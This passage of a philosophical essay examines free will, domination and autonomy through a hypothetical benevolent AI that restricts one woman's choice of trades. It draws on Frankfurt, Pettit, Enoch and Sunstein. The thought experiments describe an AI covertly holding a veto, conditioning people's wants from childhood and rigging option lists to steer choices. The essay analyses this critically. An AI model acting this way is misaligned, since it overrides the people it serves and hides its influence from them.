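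- Derk Pereboom has the device watch for something Jones would need in order to decide otherwise. In his example, Joe is inclined to cheat on his taxes, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason came to mind. One might occur to him at any moment, and even then it might not change his mind. The device would step in if it did. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats while the device stays idle.
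- David Hunt removes the sign altogether. The process in Jones's brain runs its own undetermined course, but every path that would have led to a different decision is blocked. Fischer describes this as bringing Locke's locked door into the head.
- Alfred Mele and David Robb imagine a process that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it himself at that moment. It does not need to predict him.

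Critics say that blocking every path but one is hard to distinguish from determining the decision. Pereboom's case avoids this problem, but one may suspect that the absence of a moral reason settled Joe's decision. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* distinguishes a choice left undetermined by each earlier moment from one left undetermined by all the earlier moments together. Joe's decision was undetermined in the first sense, because a moral reason could still have occurred to him at each moment before he decided, but perhaps not in the second. Kane's argument rules out only examples in which the choice is undetermined in the second sense.

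Widerker used to defend the principle of alternative possibilities but now thinks it is probably false, according to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015). Lockie's *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (2014) argues that the newer examples by Widerker and Pereboom still fail to refute it.

Little of this affects an AI that merely allocates training places. It doesn't need to predict Mara's decision from a twitch, because it can wait for her application and refuse it. In that case she could have decided otherwise, so even a defender of the principle can hold her responsible for choosing carpentry. The dilemma matters only if the AI would stop her from even making a different decision.

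### Wanting only what is on offer

The example of Black works because Black does nothing. As Fischer stressed in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), showing that people can be responsible without control does not show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Determining causes actually produce what a person does, whereas Black only waits. A designer who shapes people's wants in advance also produces what they do, by intervening so early that nobody needs to block anything later.

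The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a community of this kind, which he meant to be attractive, in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). Its planners raise the children by what Frazier, the founder, calls "behavioral engineering". When a visitor asks how they deal with jealousy, Frazier says they first make sure nobody needs it, then eliminate it like any other emotion that has stopped being useful. The planners also shape what people want. Members can do whatever they want, and Frazier thinks this makes them free, but they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have.

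Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. It is covert because the people being controlled don't notice it, and nonconstraining because it never makes them act against their will. Frazier doesn't have to frustrate what people want, as a robber does, because he has decided what they will want.

Suppose the AI had steered Mara from the age of three, through toys, praise and school trips, so that at eighteen she would want one of the five trades. It then opens all two hundred to her, with no veto and no implant, and she picks carpentry. She now has forty times as many options as before, and any rule that counts options gives her option set the highest score. But the AI has had far more influence on her career than when it was only ready to block her.

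Kane, in *Free Will*, uses a similar case to show that open alternatives are not enough for free will. In it, God fixes everyone's motives in advance but leaves some things to chance. An assassin aims at the prime minister but hits an aide because his arm twitches. He could have done otherwise, since the twitch might not have happened, but he could not have *wanted* otherwise. Kane concludes that a free person must sometimes be able to act in more than one way willingly, on purpose and for reasons. If Mara's conditioning were complete, she could become a diver only by mistake, such as by ticking the wrong box.

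### Does it matter who designed the wants?

Pereboom turned such cases into an argument against responsibility in general in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, and he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. (Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true.) Pereboom varies how Plum came to reason as he did:

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
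|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his thinking directly as he deliberates |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything |

Most people deny that Plum is responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. *Walden Two* resembles the third case.

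Mele's examples isolate the role of a person's history. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he describes Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values her work above all else, and Beth, an equally able colleague with a more relaxed life. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight, without her knowledge, so that she has Ann's values. The two women now have the same wants, including the same wants about their wants, yet Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous with respect to them. In a later example, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg in a deterministic world, knowing that the man who grows from it will perform a certain act thirty years later, and she never interferes again.

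Some compatibilists accept that designed people can be responsible. Frankfurt holds that if a person identifies with his wants, it doesn't matter how he came to have them. Nobody chooses the character he starts with, and it is not obvious why a planned character should be less his own than one he got by luck. With this reply, compatibilists can also run Pereboom's series in reverse, from the ordinary Plum, who seems responsible, towards the programmed one.

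Fischer prefers to distinguish between kinds of causes. He agrees with Kane that a designer at the far end of the causal chain makes no difference in itself. What matters is whether the process that produces a person's choice responds to reasons, so that she would choose differently given a good enough reason. A process that a neurosurgeon is manipulating does not respond to reasons, but one shaped by an ordinary upbringing can. Fischer and Ravizza add that the process must be the person's own.

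Frankfurt's reply seems strong in Diana's case, because the man would have led exactly the same life if the same egg had formed by chance. It is much weaker in Beth's case, because she already had her own values and her dean overrode them. So deliberate design may not matter when it shapes the wants a person begins with, but still matter a great deal once she has wants of her own. This counts more against an AI that reconditions Mara at thirty than against one that surrounded her with woodwork at three.

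Fischer's test shows what is still wrong with some early conditioning. If the AI gave Mara a head start in carpentry, but she would take diving seriously after meeting a diver who loved the work, she is in the same position as any carpenter's daughter. If the AI trained her so that nothing she could learn about diving would interest her, her judgement about diving is damaged, and making diving available to her does not repair it.

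### One choice and a whole life

Frankfurt's argument assumes that Jones decides for his own reasons but does not defend that assumption, and *Walden Two* raises doubts about it. If Mara's reasons are her own, Frankfurt makes a good case that the AI's unused veto does not reduce her responsibility for choosing carpentry. Whether she is part author of her life, as Raz puts it, also depends on how she came to have those reasons, and the story of Jones and Black begins when Jones already has his.

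Kane's account is about this earlier stage. He defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer of some of one's own purposes. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Kane allows that this may have been literally true and that Luther was still responsible, provided that earlier struggles that he could have resolved either way had helped form his character. On this account, a person needs alternatives only in some of the choices that make her who she is.

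Kane also says that if a controller like Black never intervened in a person's life, the controller's presence would not reduce her ultimate responsibility. Fischer finds this hard to square with Kane's demand for alternatives. Kane replies with the same dilemma. A choice that forms someone's character must be undetermined, so a controller cannot be certain of it beforehand and must either step in, which makes the choice determined, or leave it open. On this view, a controller who never intervened in Mara's life must have left her some real alternatives.

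A strict controller is unlikely to go a person's whole life without having to act through luck alone. Suppose Mara makes forty major decisions in her life, each with a one in twenty chance that she will want something the AI would block. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it never has to act is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent. With a one in a hundred chance each time, it is about 67 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, and someone with settled tastes might go through life without wanting anything forbidden. But if a strict AI has never had to stop anyone in a whole town, the more likely explanations are that it has influenced what people want or that they know about the veto and have given up trying.

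Black has to stay hidden for Frankfurt's second premise to hold. If Mara finds out about the AI's veto, she may not bother to consider diving, or may start to find fault with it, as Elster's fox did with the grapes. She would then be deciding differently than she would have without the AI, even though it had done nothing to stop her. (Critics of domination object to the veto whether or not she finds out.) Telling her about the veto would be more honest than keeping it secret, but it would also let the veto influence her choices.

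## Limits set by a well-meaning power

Black's readiness to step in leaves Jones responsible for what he does, but it may make him less free. Political philosophers disagree about whether a person is free if someone else could remove her options at will. They also disagree about whether it matters if a person, rather than the weather, removes an option, and whether a kind motive makes any difference.

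### Closed doors and frustrated wishes

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes negative liberty, which concerns how far other people interfere with someone, from positive liberty, which concerns who controls her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains the difference in terms of doors. Negative liberty depends on how many doors are open to a person, while positive liberty depends more on her going through the right doors for the right reasons.

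Only other people can take away negative liberty. A man who can't jump ten feet in the air, or can't understand the darker pages of Hegel, lacks an ability, but nobody has coerced him. Poverty is a harder case, because a man who can't afford bread is as unable to have it as if the law forbade it. Berlin thinks that whether he is unfree depends on why he is poor. He can complain of coercion if other people's arrangements keep him poor, but not if his poverty is like lameness. So two people who agree about what a man can do may still disagree about whether he is free, because they hold different economic theories.

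Berlin is not quite consistent about intentions. He says that coercion implies deliberate interference, but soon adds that other people can oppress someone by frustrating his wishes "with or without the intention of doing so". On the second, looser view, the AI could oppress Mara by closing the diving school merely to save money.

Berlin reads Mill as holding that anyone who blocks every door but one, however benevolently, denies that the other person has a life of his own to live. Berlin accepts that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified and may even leave them with more liberty. He objects when the coercer adds that they are not really being coerced, because their wiser selves have chosen the same thing. The AI could therefore argue that Mara will live longer if she never dives, but not that she has unknowingly chosen this herself. Giving up some liberty for safety may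 be worthwhile, but it is still a loss of liberty.

In a footnote, Berlin says that the extent of a person's negative liberty seems to depend on how many possibilities she has, how easy they are to realise, how much they matter to her plans, how far deliberate human acts open or close them, and how much she and her society value them. He doubts that anyone could combine these precisely. A flood or a decree could leave Mara with the same trades, equally easy to enter. The two cases would then differ only in whether deliberate human acts had closed the other trades.

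Berlin's lecture defines oppression as frustrating someone's wishes. By that definition, a tyrant could free people by conditioning them to want less, an objection that Elster took up. These people might well feel free, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, a former slave, felt freer than his master. Berlin corrected the definition in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), where freedom depends on which doors are open to a person, whatever that person wants.

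### Pettit's argument from flattery

Berlin's correction still leaves out who controls the options. In the lecture he says that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty, perhaps more than a democracy would. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks Berlin's own reasoning rules this out. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), he compares Berlin's objection to Thomas Hobbes with a parallel objection to Berlin. Hobbes had called a person free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. The table simplifies both arguments.

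| | Berlin against Hobbes | Pettit against Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose that | a person is free if nobody obstructs the option he prefers | a person is free if nobody obstructs any of his options |
| Then | a prisoner can free himself by coming to prefer his cell | a slave can free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone |
| But | nobody can free himself by adapting his wants | nobody can free himself by winning favour |
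| So | the options he doesn't prefer must be open too | nobody may have unchecked power to close his options |

Pettit calls this ideal "freedom as nondomination". If a person's options are pictured as doors, Hobbes requires only that the door the person pushes be open, while Berlin requires that all the doors be open. Pettit also requires that no doorkeeper be able to shut them at will.

The word "unchecked" matters because interference and domination can each occur without the other. A kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him. Now suppose a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only with a day's notice. If he asks for it at once and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. Likewise, if Mara asked the AI to hide dangerous trades from her and could cancel the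 request, the AI would not dominate her by hiding them. It would dominate her if it hid them on its own judgement and she could not overrule it.

### Objections to the argument

The cases in the table's two columns differ in whether the person's options change. When the prisoner comes to like his cell, the door stays locked, but when the slave wins his master's favour, he can go where he previously couldn't. The claim that flattery cannot make anyone freer is therefore much less obvious than the same claim about adaptation. Pettit would answer that the slave has gained only permission. That seems right if the master can withdraw it, but if the slave charms his master into signing a document that frees him for good, flattery has made him freer.

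Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of negative liberty, offer another explanation of what is wrong with the flatterer's position. They think we should ask which combinations of actions a person could perform. Suppose a benefactor lets Mara dive as long as she never criticises him. She can do either but not both, so one of the four combinations of diving or not diving with criticising or keeping quiet is closed to her. A theory concerned only with interference can therefore explain why she is less free than someone who can do both.

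Suppose instead that the benefactor is kind whatever Mara says about him. All four combinations are then open to her. In Carter and Kramer's view, a person's freedom depends on how probable it is that someone would stop her, not on whether someone has the power to. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours, but who dislikes power and lives quietly in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant hardly reduces their freedom, because he is extremely unlikely to interfere with them.

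The relevant probability is the probability that someone would stop a person *if she tried*. If it were the overall probability of interference, a designer could lower it by discouraging her from trying. In the case of the secret veto, the AI has resolved to block Mara if she applies for diving, so the relevant probability is close to one. Carter and Kramer can therefore call her unfree to dive, even though the AI never uses the veto. They disagree with Pettit only about a power that its holder would not use even if the person tried.

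In a hypothetical example, two towns now offer all two hundred trades. In one, a benefactor controls the schools, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he closes the diving school for good. In the other, an elected council controls them, and the chance is 5 per cent. After ten years, the chance that the school is still open is about 90 per cent under the benefactor and 60 per cent under the council. If only probability matters, people in the benefactor's town have more freedom to become divers. Pettit would reply that they dive only with the benefactor's permission, however reliable he is.

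In his reply, Pettit identifies something people have reason to dislike, but his argument from flattery doesn't show that it is a lack of freedom. The argument is most convincing when the subordinate has to humble herself to win the master's goodwill, and Carter and Kramer can explain that case. It gives much less support to the claim that the giant's neighbours are unfree. The practical argument against the benefactor is stronger. Someone has to estimate his 1 per cent from his past behaviour, and if he changes his mind, his neighbours can't do anything about it.

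Jonah Goldwater rejects both of Pettit's claims about domination and interference. He argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference contain interference that Pettit overlooked. He also thinks government regulation interferes with people but may leave them free on balance by protecting them from worse interference. If he is right, a liberal doesn't need the idea of domination to object to a master or to accept a good law. Goldwater would still have to explain what interference the giant's neighbours suffer.

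Niko Kolodny, who discusses domination in *The Pecking Order* (2023), objects that the power to interfere is everywhere. If enough of Mara's neighbours joined forces, they could keep her out of the water, and no law could protect her if everyone ignored it. If their mere ability to do this dominated her, everybody would always be dominated, and no institution could change that. Defenders of Pettit reply that a scattered crowd is not an agent, so it has no will to impose, though it could become an agent by organising.

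Kolodny thinks that people who object to masters are really objecting to being another individual's inferior. This explains why a master is more troubling than a crowd, since a crowd of equals need not rank above anyone, and why the slave's position is objectionable however many options he has. Kolodny's diagnosis seems better than Pettit's in Kramer's example, because if the giant really has withdrawn from his neighbours' affairs, it is hard to see how they live as his inferiors. He would count as a superior if he stayed in town and everybody waited to hear what he would allow.

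### Preferences with an unjust cause

Carter, Kramer and Pettit are concerned with Mara's options. Enoch asks when other people's treatment of her makes her preferences less her own, and he asks the same about Mill's polygamous wives. He answers that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice to the person helped to shape it in the appropriate way. The fox who stops wanting grapes he can't reach has probably changed his mind for a bad reason, but nobody wronged him. If someone had taken away grapes that were within his reach and rightfully his, his new indifference to them would not be autonomous.

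Enoch prefers this account to one based on the content of a person's preferences. If someone wants something bad and others use unjust means to make him want something good, his new preference is clearly not autonomous, however good its content. Conversely, a woman might go hungry purely out of love so that her husband can eat more, in a place where nobody expects it of her. Her choice may be regrettable, but Enoch doesn't see a failure of autonomy in it. When a woman does the same in a society that routinely violates her rights, her preference isn't autonomous even if she endorses it, and her endorsement may show how deep the oppression goes.

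An injustice in a preference's history doesn't always make the preference less autonomous. Suppose a kidnapper locks Enoch in a room for years with a piano and not much else, and Enoch grows to love playing. The kidnapping was unjust, but it seems irrelevant to his love of the piano, so after his release the preference is his own. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly how an injustice must be connected to a preference to undermine its autonomy. He thinks a preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the larger its part in producing the preference.

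In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), Richard Pettigrew points out that choices based on preferences that are nonautonomous by Enoch's criterion lack the usual protection against interference. The criterion could therefore be misused, since a designer who had wronged Mara could cite the damage as a reason to discount what she wants and interfere further.

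Pettigrew has since tried to say more precisely which unjust pressures spoil a preference. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to it, and play that had seemed dull comes to look like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective. He contrasts this with a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery after a lifetime of films, lessons and parental advice teaching that only productive lives have value. The patient had room to think but had no other ways of thinking to draw on.

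This contrast helps in judging lists. Suppose an unjust list pushes Mara into carpentry, and she comes to love it through years of handling wood. Her attachment resembles Holt's. Lena's liking for carpentry is sound because she has also handled wood, but her belief that no other work compares with it resembles the patient's belief about productive lives.

### When the designer has done no wrong

If the AI wronged Mara by leaving out diving, its good intentions do not make her preferences autonomous, because Enoch's test depends on whether there was an injustice, not on whether anyone meant harm. Even a justified limit on someone's options can fail this test. In an emergency, a town might requisition a diving school that its students had a right to attend. If the need was great enough, the town acted rightly, but on Enoch's view the students' rights still mattered, and any resulting loss of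 interest in diving would not be fully autonomous.

If the AI did no injustice, this part of Enoch's account gives Mara no ground for complaint. Two women could then have the same five trades to choose from and lose interest in diving by the same psychological process, yet one would be less autonomous because only she had been entitled to a place at the diving school. Enoch accepts that autonomy can depend on moral history in this way, because he thinks someone whose preferences an injustice has shaped is like a pawn in another person's game. But a designer who owns all the schools and owes nobody a place could treat Mara as a pawn too, and she would not be any more the author of her life just because he had violated no right. Enoch can allow for this, because he claims that freedom from unjust causes is necessary for full autonomy, not that it is sufficient.

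To avoid circularity, Enoch also says that the injustice can't consist in the damage to autonomy that it is meant to explain. A critic who thinks the AI's list is unjust only because it changes what people want therefore can't use his test. She would need an independent injustice, such as denying people training or information they have a right to. An earlier attack on someone's autonomy would count. If the AI wrongly hid the other 195 occupations from Mara last year, that could explain why her love of carpentry is less autonomous now.

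### Someone always arranges the options

Defenders of a designer often point out that options always come in some arrangement. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a school cafeteria in which children take more of whatever food is easiest to see and reach. The manager can put the fruit first, put the cakes first, or order the food at random, but she has to put it in some order. Thaler and Sunstein call anyone in her position a choice architect. Since she will influence the children whatever she does, they argue that she should arrange the food for the children's good.

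A nudge predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. *Nudges and Choice Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains that a nudge must also be easy to avoid. Sunstein (2024) counts recommendations and warnings as nudges, but not fines, taxes or subsidies.

By this definition, the AI doesn't nudge Mara when it withholds 195 occupations. It would nudge her if it showed her the five trades first, with a link to the rest. The difference depends on how easily she could use the link, since a list she could extend only after a year of applications would be almost as restrictive as one she couldn't extend at all. A nudge leaves her option set unchanged but may change how she ranks the options. If she never follows the link, she could come to think of the five trades as the normal ones, as Lena does.

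The argument that someone must arrange the options does not justify removing any of them. A cafeteria must put one dish first, but it can still serve the others. The argument does apply to some restrictions, because no town can afford to teach every trade and somebody has to decide which ones it will teach. Even then, it shows only that there must be some list, not that the present designer should draw it up or that nobody should be able to overrule it. An arrangement also need not be designed to produce a particular result. An alphabetical list of two hundred occupations would favour accountancy, but nobody would have decided that Mara should become an accountant.

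Giving governments this power worries people who share Pettit's view of freedom. They fear what Andreas Schmidt, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, calls "alien control", a relation in which some people can impose their will on others. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) argues that governments can nudge without alien control if the nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. In a blog post with the same title, Schmidt (2018) mentions the Dutch senate's decision that month, by 38 votes to 36, to make everyone an organ donor unless they opt out. Those who dislike the new default know about it, know who voted for it, and can vote against them or opt out.

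Schmidt (2018) also points out that private companies nudge people all the time, so people would still be influenced if the government stopped. Public nudges can help bring companies' influence under democratic control. This is a good reply to people who object only to state influence, but it doesn't make a particular nudge transparent or accountable. Few people who come across a default learn who chose it or how to change it, so transparency and accountability require more than a published policy. Both requirements should be stricter for a list Mara can't get around than for a nudge, which she can ignore if she dislikes it.

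### The same five trades, closed in five ways

Suppose that in every case Mara can choose from the same five trades, knows about the other 195, would have liked to be a diver, and chooses carpentry. The cases in the table differ in how the other trades came to be closed to her, with one feature changed at a time. The verdicts come from applying Berlin's, Pettit's and Enoch's views to these invented cases.

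| Who or what closed the other trades | What changes | Berlin: is she less free? | Pettit: is she dominated? | Enoch: does her preference have an unjust cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood | – | No, only less able | No | No |
| A market | Human acts closed them | Depends on why the market did so | No, unless one firm controls the jobs | Only if the market's background wronged her |
| A legislature | Somebody meant to close them | Yes | No, if citizens share control of it | Only if the law violated her rights |
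| An unaccountable benefactor | Nobody can overrule the decision | Yes | Yes | Only if he owed her more |
| A parent | She is a child | Yes | Not if the law limits the parent's power | Only if the parent failed in a duty to her |

The flood destroys every school except those for the five trades. It leaves Mara with as few options as a ban would, and she may be just as unhappy about it. Anyone who cares about how good her options are has the same reason to rebuild the schools as to repeal a ban. Her lack of options no longer has a purely natural cause if officials neglected the river banks, or if someone who could easily reopen the diving school refuses. A designer who controls all the training places therefore can't keep blaming the flood for her limited options.

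In the market case, the schools closed because too few people paid for the courses. Thousands of customers contributed to this without thinking of Mara. If they were on roughly equal terms, it is hard to say that anyone imposed anything on her. If most would-be divers could not pay because of an earlier injustice, her loss has a human and perhaps unjust cause, even though no one intended it. The list of options would look the same in both cases.

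The legislature closes the same schools on purpose, citing public safety. Raz would object that deliberate interference invades Mara's independence, which neither the flood nor the market does. But she can vote, campaign and go to court, and if she loses, she can think of the result as bad luck in a fair process. Pettit uses whether citizens can think this way as a rough test of whether a state dominates them. The test becomes harder to pass if Mara belongs to a small group of divers who lose every vote. Her formally equal share of control over the legislature would then never get her anything, and a well-meaning majority could treat her much as a benefactor would.

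The benefactor closes the schools for the same reason as the legislature, with the same result. On Berlin's account of negative liberty, there is no difference between them, because both deliberately remove the same options. Pettit sees a large difference, which would remain even if the benefactor reopened all two hundred trades, provided he could still close them again. For Carter and Kramer, the answer depends on what the benefactor would do if Mara tried something he disliked. On Enoch's test, it depends on whether he owed her the training.

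If the benefactor became selfish but wanted exactly the same list, Mara would have the same options and still couldn't overrule him. His motives do affect how much anyone should blame him, and they are evidence of what he will do next. A benefactor who wants her to be safe will probably reopen the diving school if the equipment improves, while one who makes money from carpenters will not. An independent panel that could hear her appeal would change Pettit's verdict even if it agreed with the benefactor this time, whereas Berlin's would change only if the panel reopened a trade.

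In the parent's case, Mara is fourteen, and her father will pay for only five kinds of training. Like the benefactor, he decides alone and means well, yet most people accept his power over her more readily than they would accept the benefactor's. This is because a child can't yet judge for herself what is worth pursuing, and a parent's power is supposed to help her learn to, and then to end. If Mara's father had raised her so that she could never question his list, he would have lost this justification. The benefactor lacks it because he decides for adults and his power has no end date. Greater knowledge can't explain the difference, since a benefactor may know far more than a parent.

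## When a benevolent AI draws up the options

A benevolent AI, meaning one that controls which options people have and sincerely aims at their good, would lack a parent's justification just as the benefactor does, though it would probably know more than he does. Someone who thinks that people could still exercise real agency under such an AI might argue as follows:

1. Everyone chooses from options that others have arranged, and people still make real choices.
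2. The AI's list can be wide and honest.
3. Someone who chooses from it acts on her own reasons.
4. So choosing from the AI's list is as real an exercise of agency as any other choice.

Part of the disagreement about this conclusion is over what "agency" means. *Brave New Nudge*, a 2026 essay from Cosmos Institute, defines agency as the capacity to get what one wants and autonomy as determining what to want. Someone with a good list of options clearly has agency in this sense. The dispute is about autonomy, so I will take "real agency" to include it.

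Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World*, proposes something close to what the argument defends. His AI-powered "choice engines" would make up for people's biases and lack of information while preserving their autonomy. They would recommend one or more options based on people's answers to questions about themselves. Someone who wants a laptop for under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds would get a few suggestions. An employer could offer its staff pension plans in the same way, and Sunstein thinks it should leave out the unsuitable ones. Some engines would only recommend, stricter ones would make bad choices harder, and the strictest would allow only the plan they rated best.

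Sunstein's main reason for involving AI is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. People in a large sample said they would pay about a dollar, on average, to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A system that knew each person could help those who need it and leave the rest alone. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) adds that these choice engines can respect people's dignity, but he warns that their makers could use them to manipulate people and wants legal safeguards.

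Mara's AI resembles the strictest engine because she can't train anywhere else, so the argument could hold for most of Sunstein's engines but not for her AI.

### One designer in place of many

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) challenges the idea behind the first premise, that some choice architecture is inevitable. Many old cities have unplanned streets because people built wherever they could. Calling that urban planning would be like calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. Likewise, before the AI, Mara had two hundred occupations to choose from because countless people wanted different things, and nobody decided that she should have those two hundred. If "arranged" covers this kind of growth, the first premise is true, but it gives us no reason to think that choosing from a list somebody drew up for her is just as good.

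Having many designers also protects people from any one designer's mistakes. Suppose ten schools decide independently whether to teach diving, and each has a one-in-two chance of leaving it out. The chance that no school teaches it is about one in a thousand. If a single AI decides for all ten with the same odds, that chance is one in two.

The same AI might also choose the library's books and the visitors who speak in schools. A girl whose parents mention only five trades normally hears of a sixth from a neighbour or a novel. If one designer controls every source of information, no independent source will correct a gap in the list.

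A defender can answer that lists drawn up by different people often have the same gaps. If other kilns also had the rule that kept Jayamma from better-paid work, she could not have escaped it by moving to one of them. A single designer could also keep a variety of options on purpose, which ten schools that copy each other would not. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the problem is one designer controlling the options, so a single human ministry would raise the same worry and several independent AIs might not. But variety maintained by one designer lasts only as long as that designer wants it to.

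### How wide the list should be

The second premise assumes that having more options is good for the chooser. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that it always is. Extra options can hurt real people because they spend effort evaluating them and feel the loss of those they pass up, whereas a perfectly rational person could ignore them. Someone who picks one dessert from fourteen gives up thirteen, and may enjoy it less than if there had been only two.

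The evidence for this effect is disputed, and in 2009 a commenter pointed to research that found no significant effect. Yudkowsky's better example doesn't depend on it. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads straight past the enemies to the goal and gives players everything they would have earned on the way. Players would enjoy the game less even if they never took the corridor. He also imagines a devil who makes a man miserable just by offering him wishes that he always refuses.

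An AI could easily create such corridors. Suppose it can make a perfect table in a minute and offers Mara one every morning. She may find carpentry less worthwhile if she has to keep declining, and she might be glad if the AI stopped offering. But she could ask it to stop, as Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up. Yudkowsky asks whether it is benevolent to offer people choices they are certain to get wrong. He doesn't answer, but he notes that removing all of someone's choices would not help them.

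Short lists can also save effort. Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) argues that a rational person may choose from an AI's shortlist without knowing whether it left off something better. She should stop searching once the best option she has found is worth more than what she can expect from searching further. This is a good defence of letting an AI pick ten films, but it assumes that she can roughly judge the AI's accuracy and is free to keep looking.

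Villiger doubts that AI can do the same for what philosophers call transformative choices, in which a person can't know beforehand what an option would be worth to her. He thinks the data an AI would need often don't exist. If becoming a diver would change what Mara values, the AI may be unable to tell whether carpentry would suit her better. A claim to have kept only the five best occupations for her would then be a guess, and an honest designer would have to say so.

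The AI could describe all five trades accurately and still select them dishonestly, using its knowledge of Mara's ranking to steer her into any of 196 of the two hundred occupations. How it uses its predictions therefore matters more than how wide the list is.

### Help that makes effort pointless

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example of how prediction can affect agency. An AI wants you to have at least a million dollars and forecasts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You could say that you earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, or that your work made no difference because the AI would have made up any shortfall. The table compares this AI with a second one that gives everybody a million and leaves anything beyond that to them.

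| You earn | The first AI tops you up to | The second AI leaves you with |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives far more help, but every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. With the first AI, you end up with the same amount whatever you earn below a million. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI helps you more and constrains you less. He worries that very strong help can break the connection between what people choose and what happens to them, and that people who believe in it may stop exerting themselves.

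An opponent could call this a strange thing to care about. Once the first AI has handed over $250 and gone, you would be poorer if you stopped working, so the money does depend on you. They could also object that your satisfaction now depends on how the AI reasoned, even when it did the same thing. Yudkowsky answers that people may care about steering their own lives as well as about where they end up. Someone trying to cure cancer should not mind who finds the cure, but living one's life is a different kind of project.

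A reader of the essay suggested putting the point more simply, by asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. I find this question more useful because it is about the AI's behaviour rather than its reasoning.

Suppose that before anyone learns Mara's tastes, every ranking of the two hundred occupations is equally likely. If the AI fixes a list of five that includes carpentry, she will become a carpenter one time in five. If it waits until it can predict her choice and then, whenever possible, lists carpentry with four occupations she likes less, she will become a carpenter 98 per cent of the time. In both cases she sees five occupations and picks her favourite, so she can't tell from the choice itself which kind of list she has.

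An AI could also use the same knowledge to offer Mara her five favourites. Her ranking would then determine both the list and the outcome, and she would always get her first choice. Fitting a list to someone's wants is quite different from fitting it to an outcome the designer prefers, though both require the same predictions.

### Does the AI make the choice?

If the AI knows that Mara would choose carpentry from one list and nursing from another, and gives her the first list, it seems to have chosen carpentry for her. Anyone who chooses between two actions, knowing exactly what each will cause, also chooses between the results. For example, someone who knows that one button opens a door and another locks it, and presses the second, has chosen to lock the door.

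The usual reply is that foreseeing a choice is different from aiming at it. A bus company may know that a certain passenger will take the 8.15, but it runs the bus because the town needs one. The AI might draw up a list to share out scarce training places and predict, without caring either way, that Mara will pick carpentry. To test this, we can ask what it would have done if it had predicted nursing. If it would have offered the same five trades, it wasn't aiming at carpentry, but if it would have replaced nursing with something she liked less, it was steering her.

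The reply does not excuse everything, because we hold people responsible for harm they foresee and could easily prevent, even when they don't want it. Suppose the AI knows that its list will put Mara in the trade she ranks 150th, and it could add her second choice with no downside. It can truthfully say that it wasn't aiming for that result, but that is a poor defence of the list. So the better a designer can predict the results of its list, the more of them it is responsible for.

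It also doesn't follow that Mara made no choice. If she picked carpentry for her own reasons, Frankfurt would hold her responsible for picking it, whatever the AI had planned. By leaving out diving, the AI settled that she would be a carpenter rather than a diver, but Mara settled that she would be a carpenter rather than a nurse, as long as the AI would have kept nursing on the list if she had preferred it. If the AI built the list so that she would pick carpentry, it settled that too. Her preference would still explain why she said "carpentry", but she would almost always have ended up in the same job if her preferences had been different.

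So a designer who selects a list while foreseeing what a person will choose isn't always making the choice for her, but comes close to it if they would have changed the list as needed to get the same result. I think this is the most important objection to the argument for agency, because it holds even if the five trades are excellent and she picks one for good reasons of her own.

Yudkowsky suggests helping people without steering them by improving the rules and then leaving those rules alone. He compares this to law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the legal results of what they do and plan around them. Gravity also makes no exceptions for individuals, so people learn how it works and use it. An AI that followed this advice would publish its rule for excluding trades, apply it to everybody, and not revise it whenever it foresaw a disappointing choice.

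Some rules that people would want are hard to state simply. A reader objected that improved rules might be so complicated that only something intelligent could apply them. For example, applying the rule "exclude trades that are too dangerous" would require judgement. A fixed rule will also sometimes lead to a result that everyone regrets, including the AI that foresaw it. Yudkowsky presents the idea only as a minimum that any better solution should match.

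### Whose reasons, after thirty years

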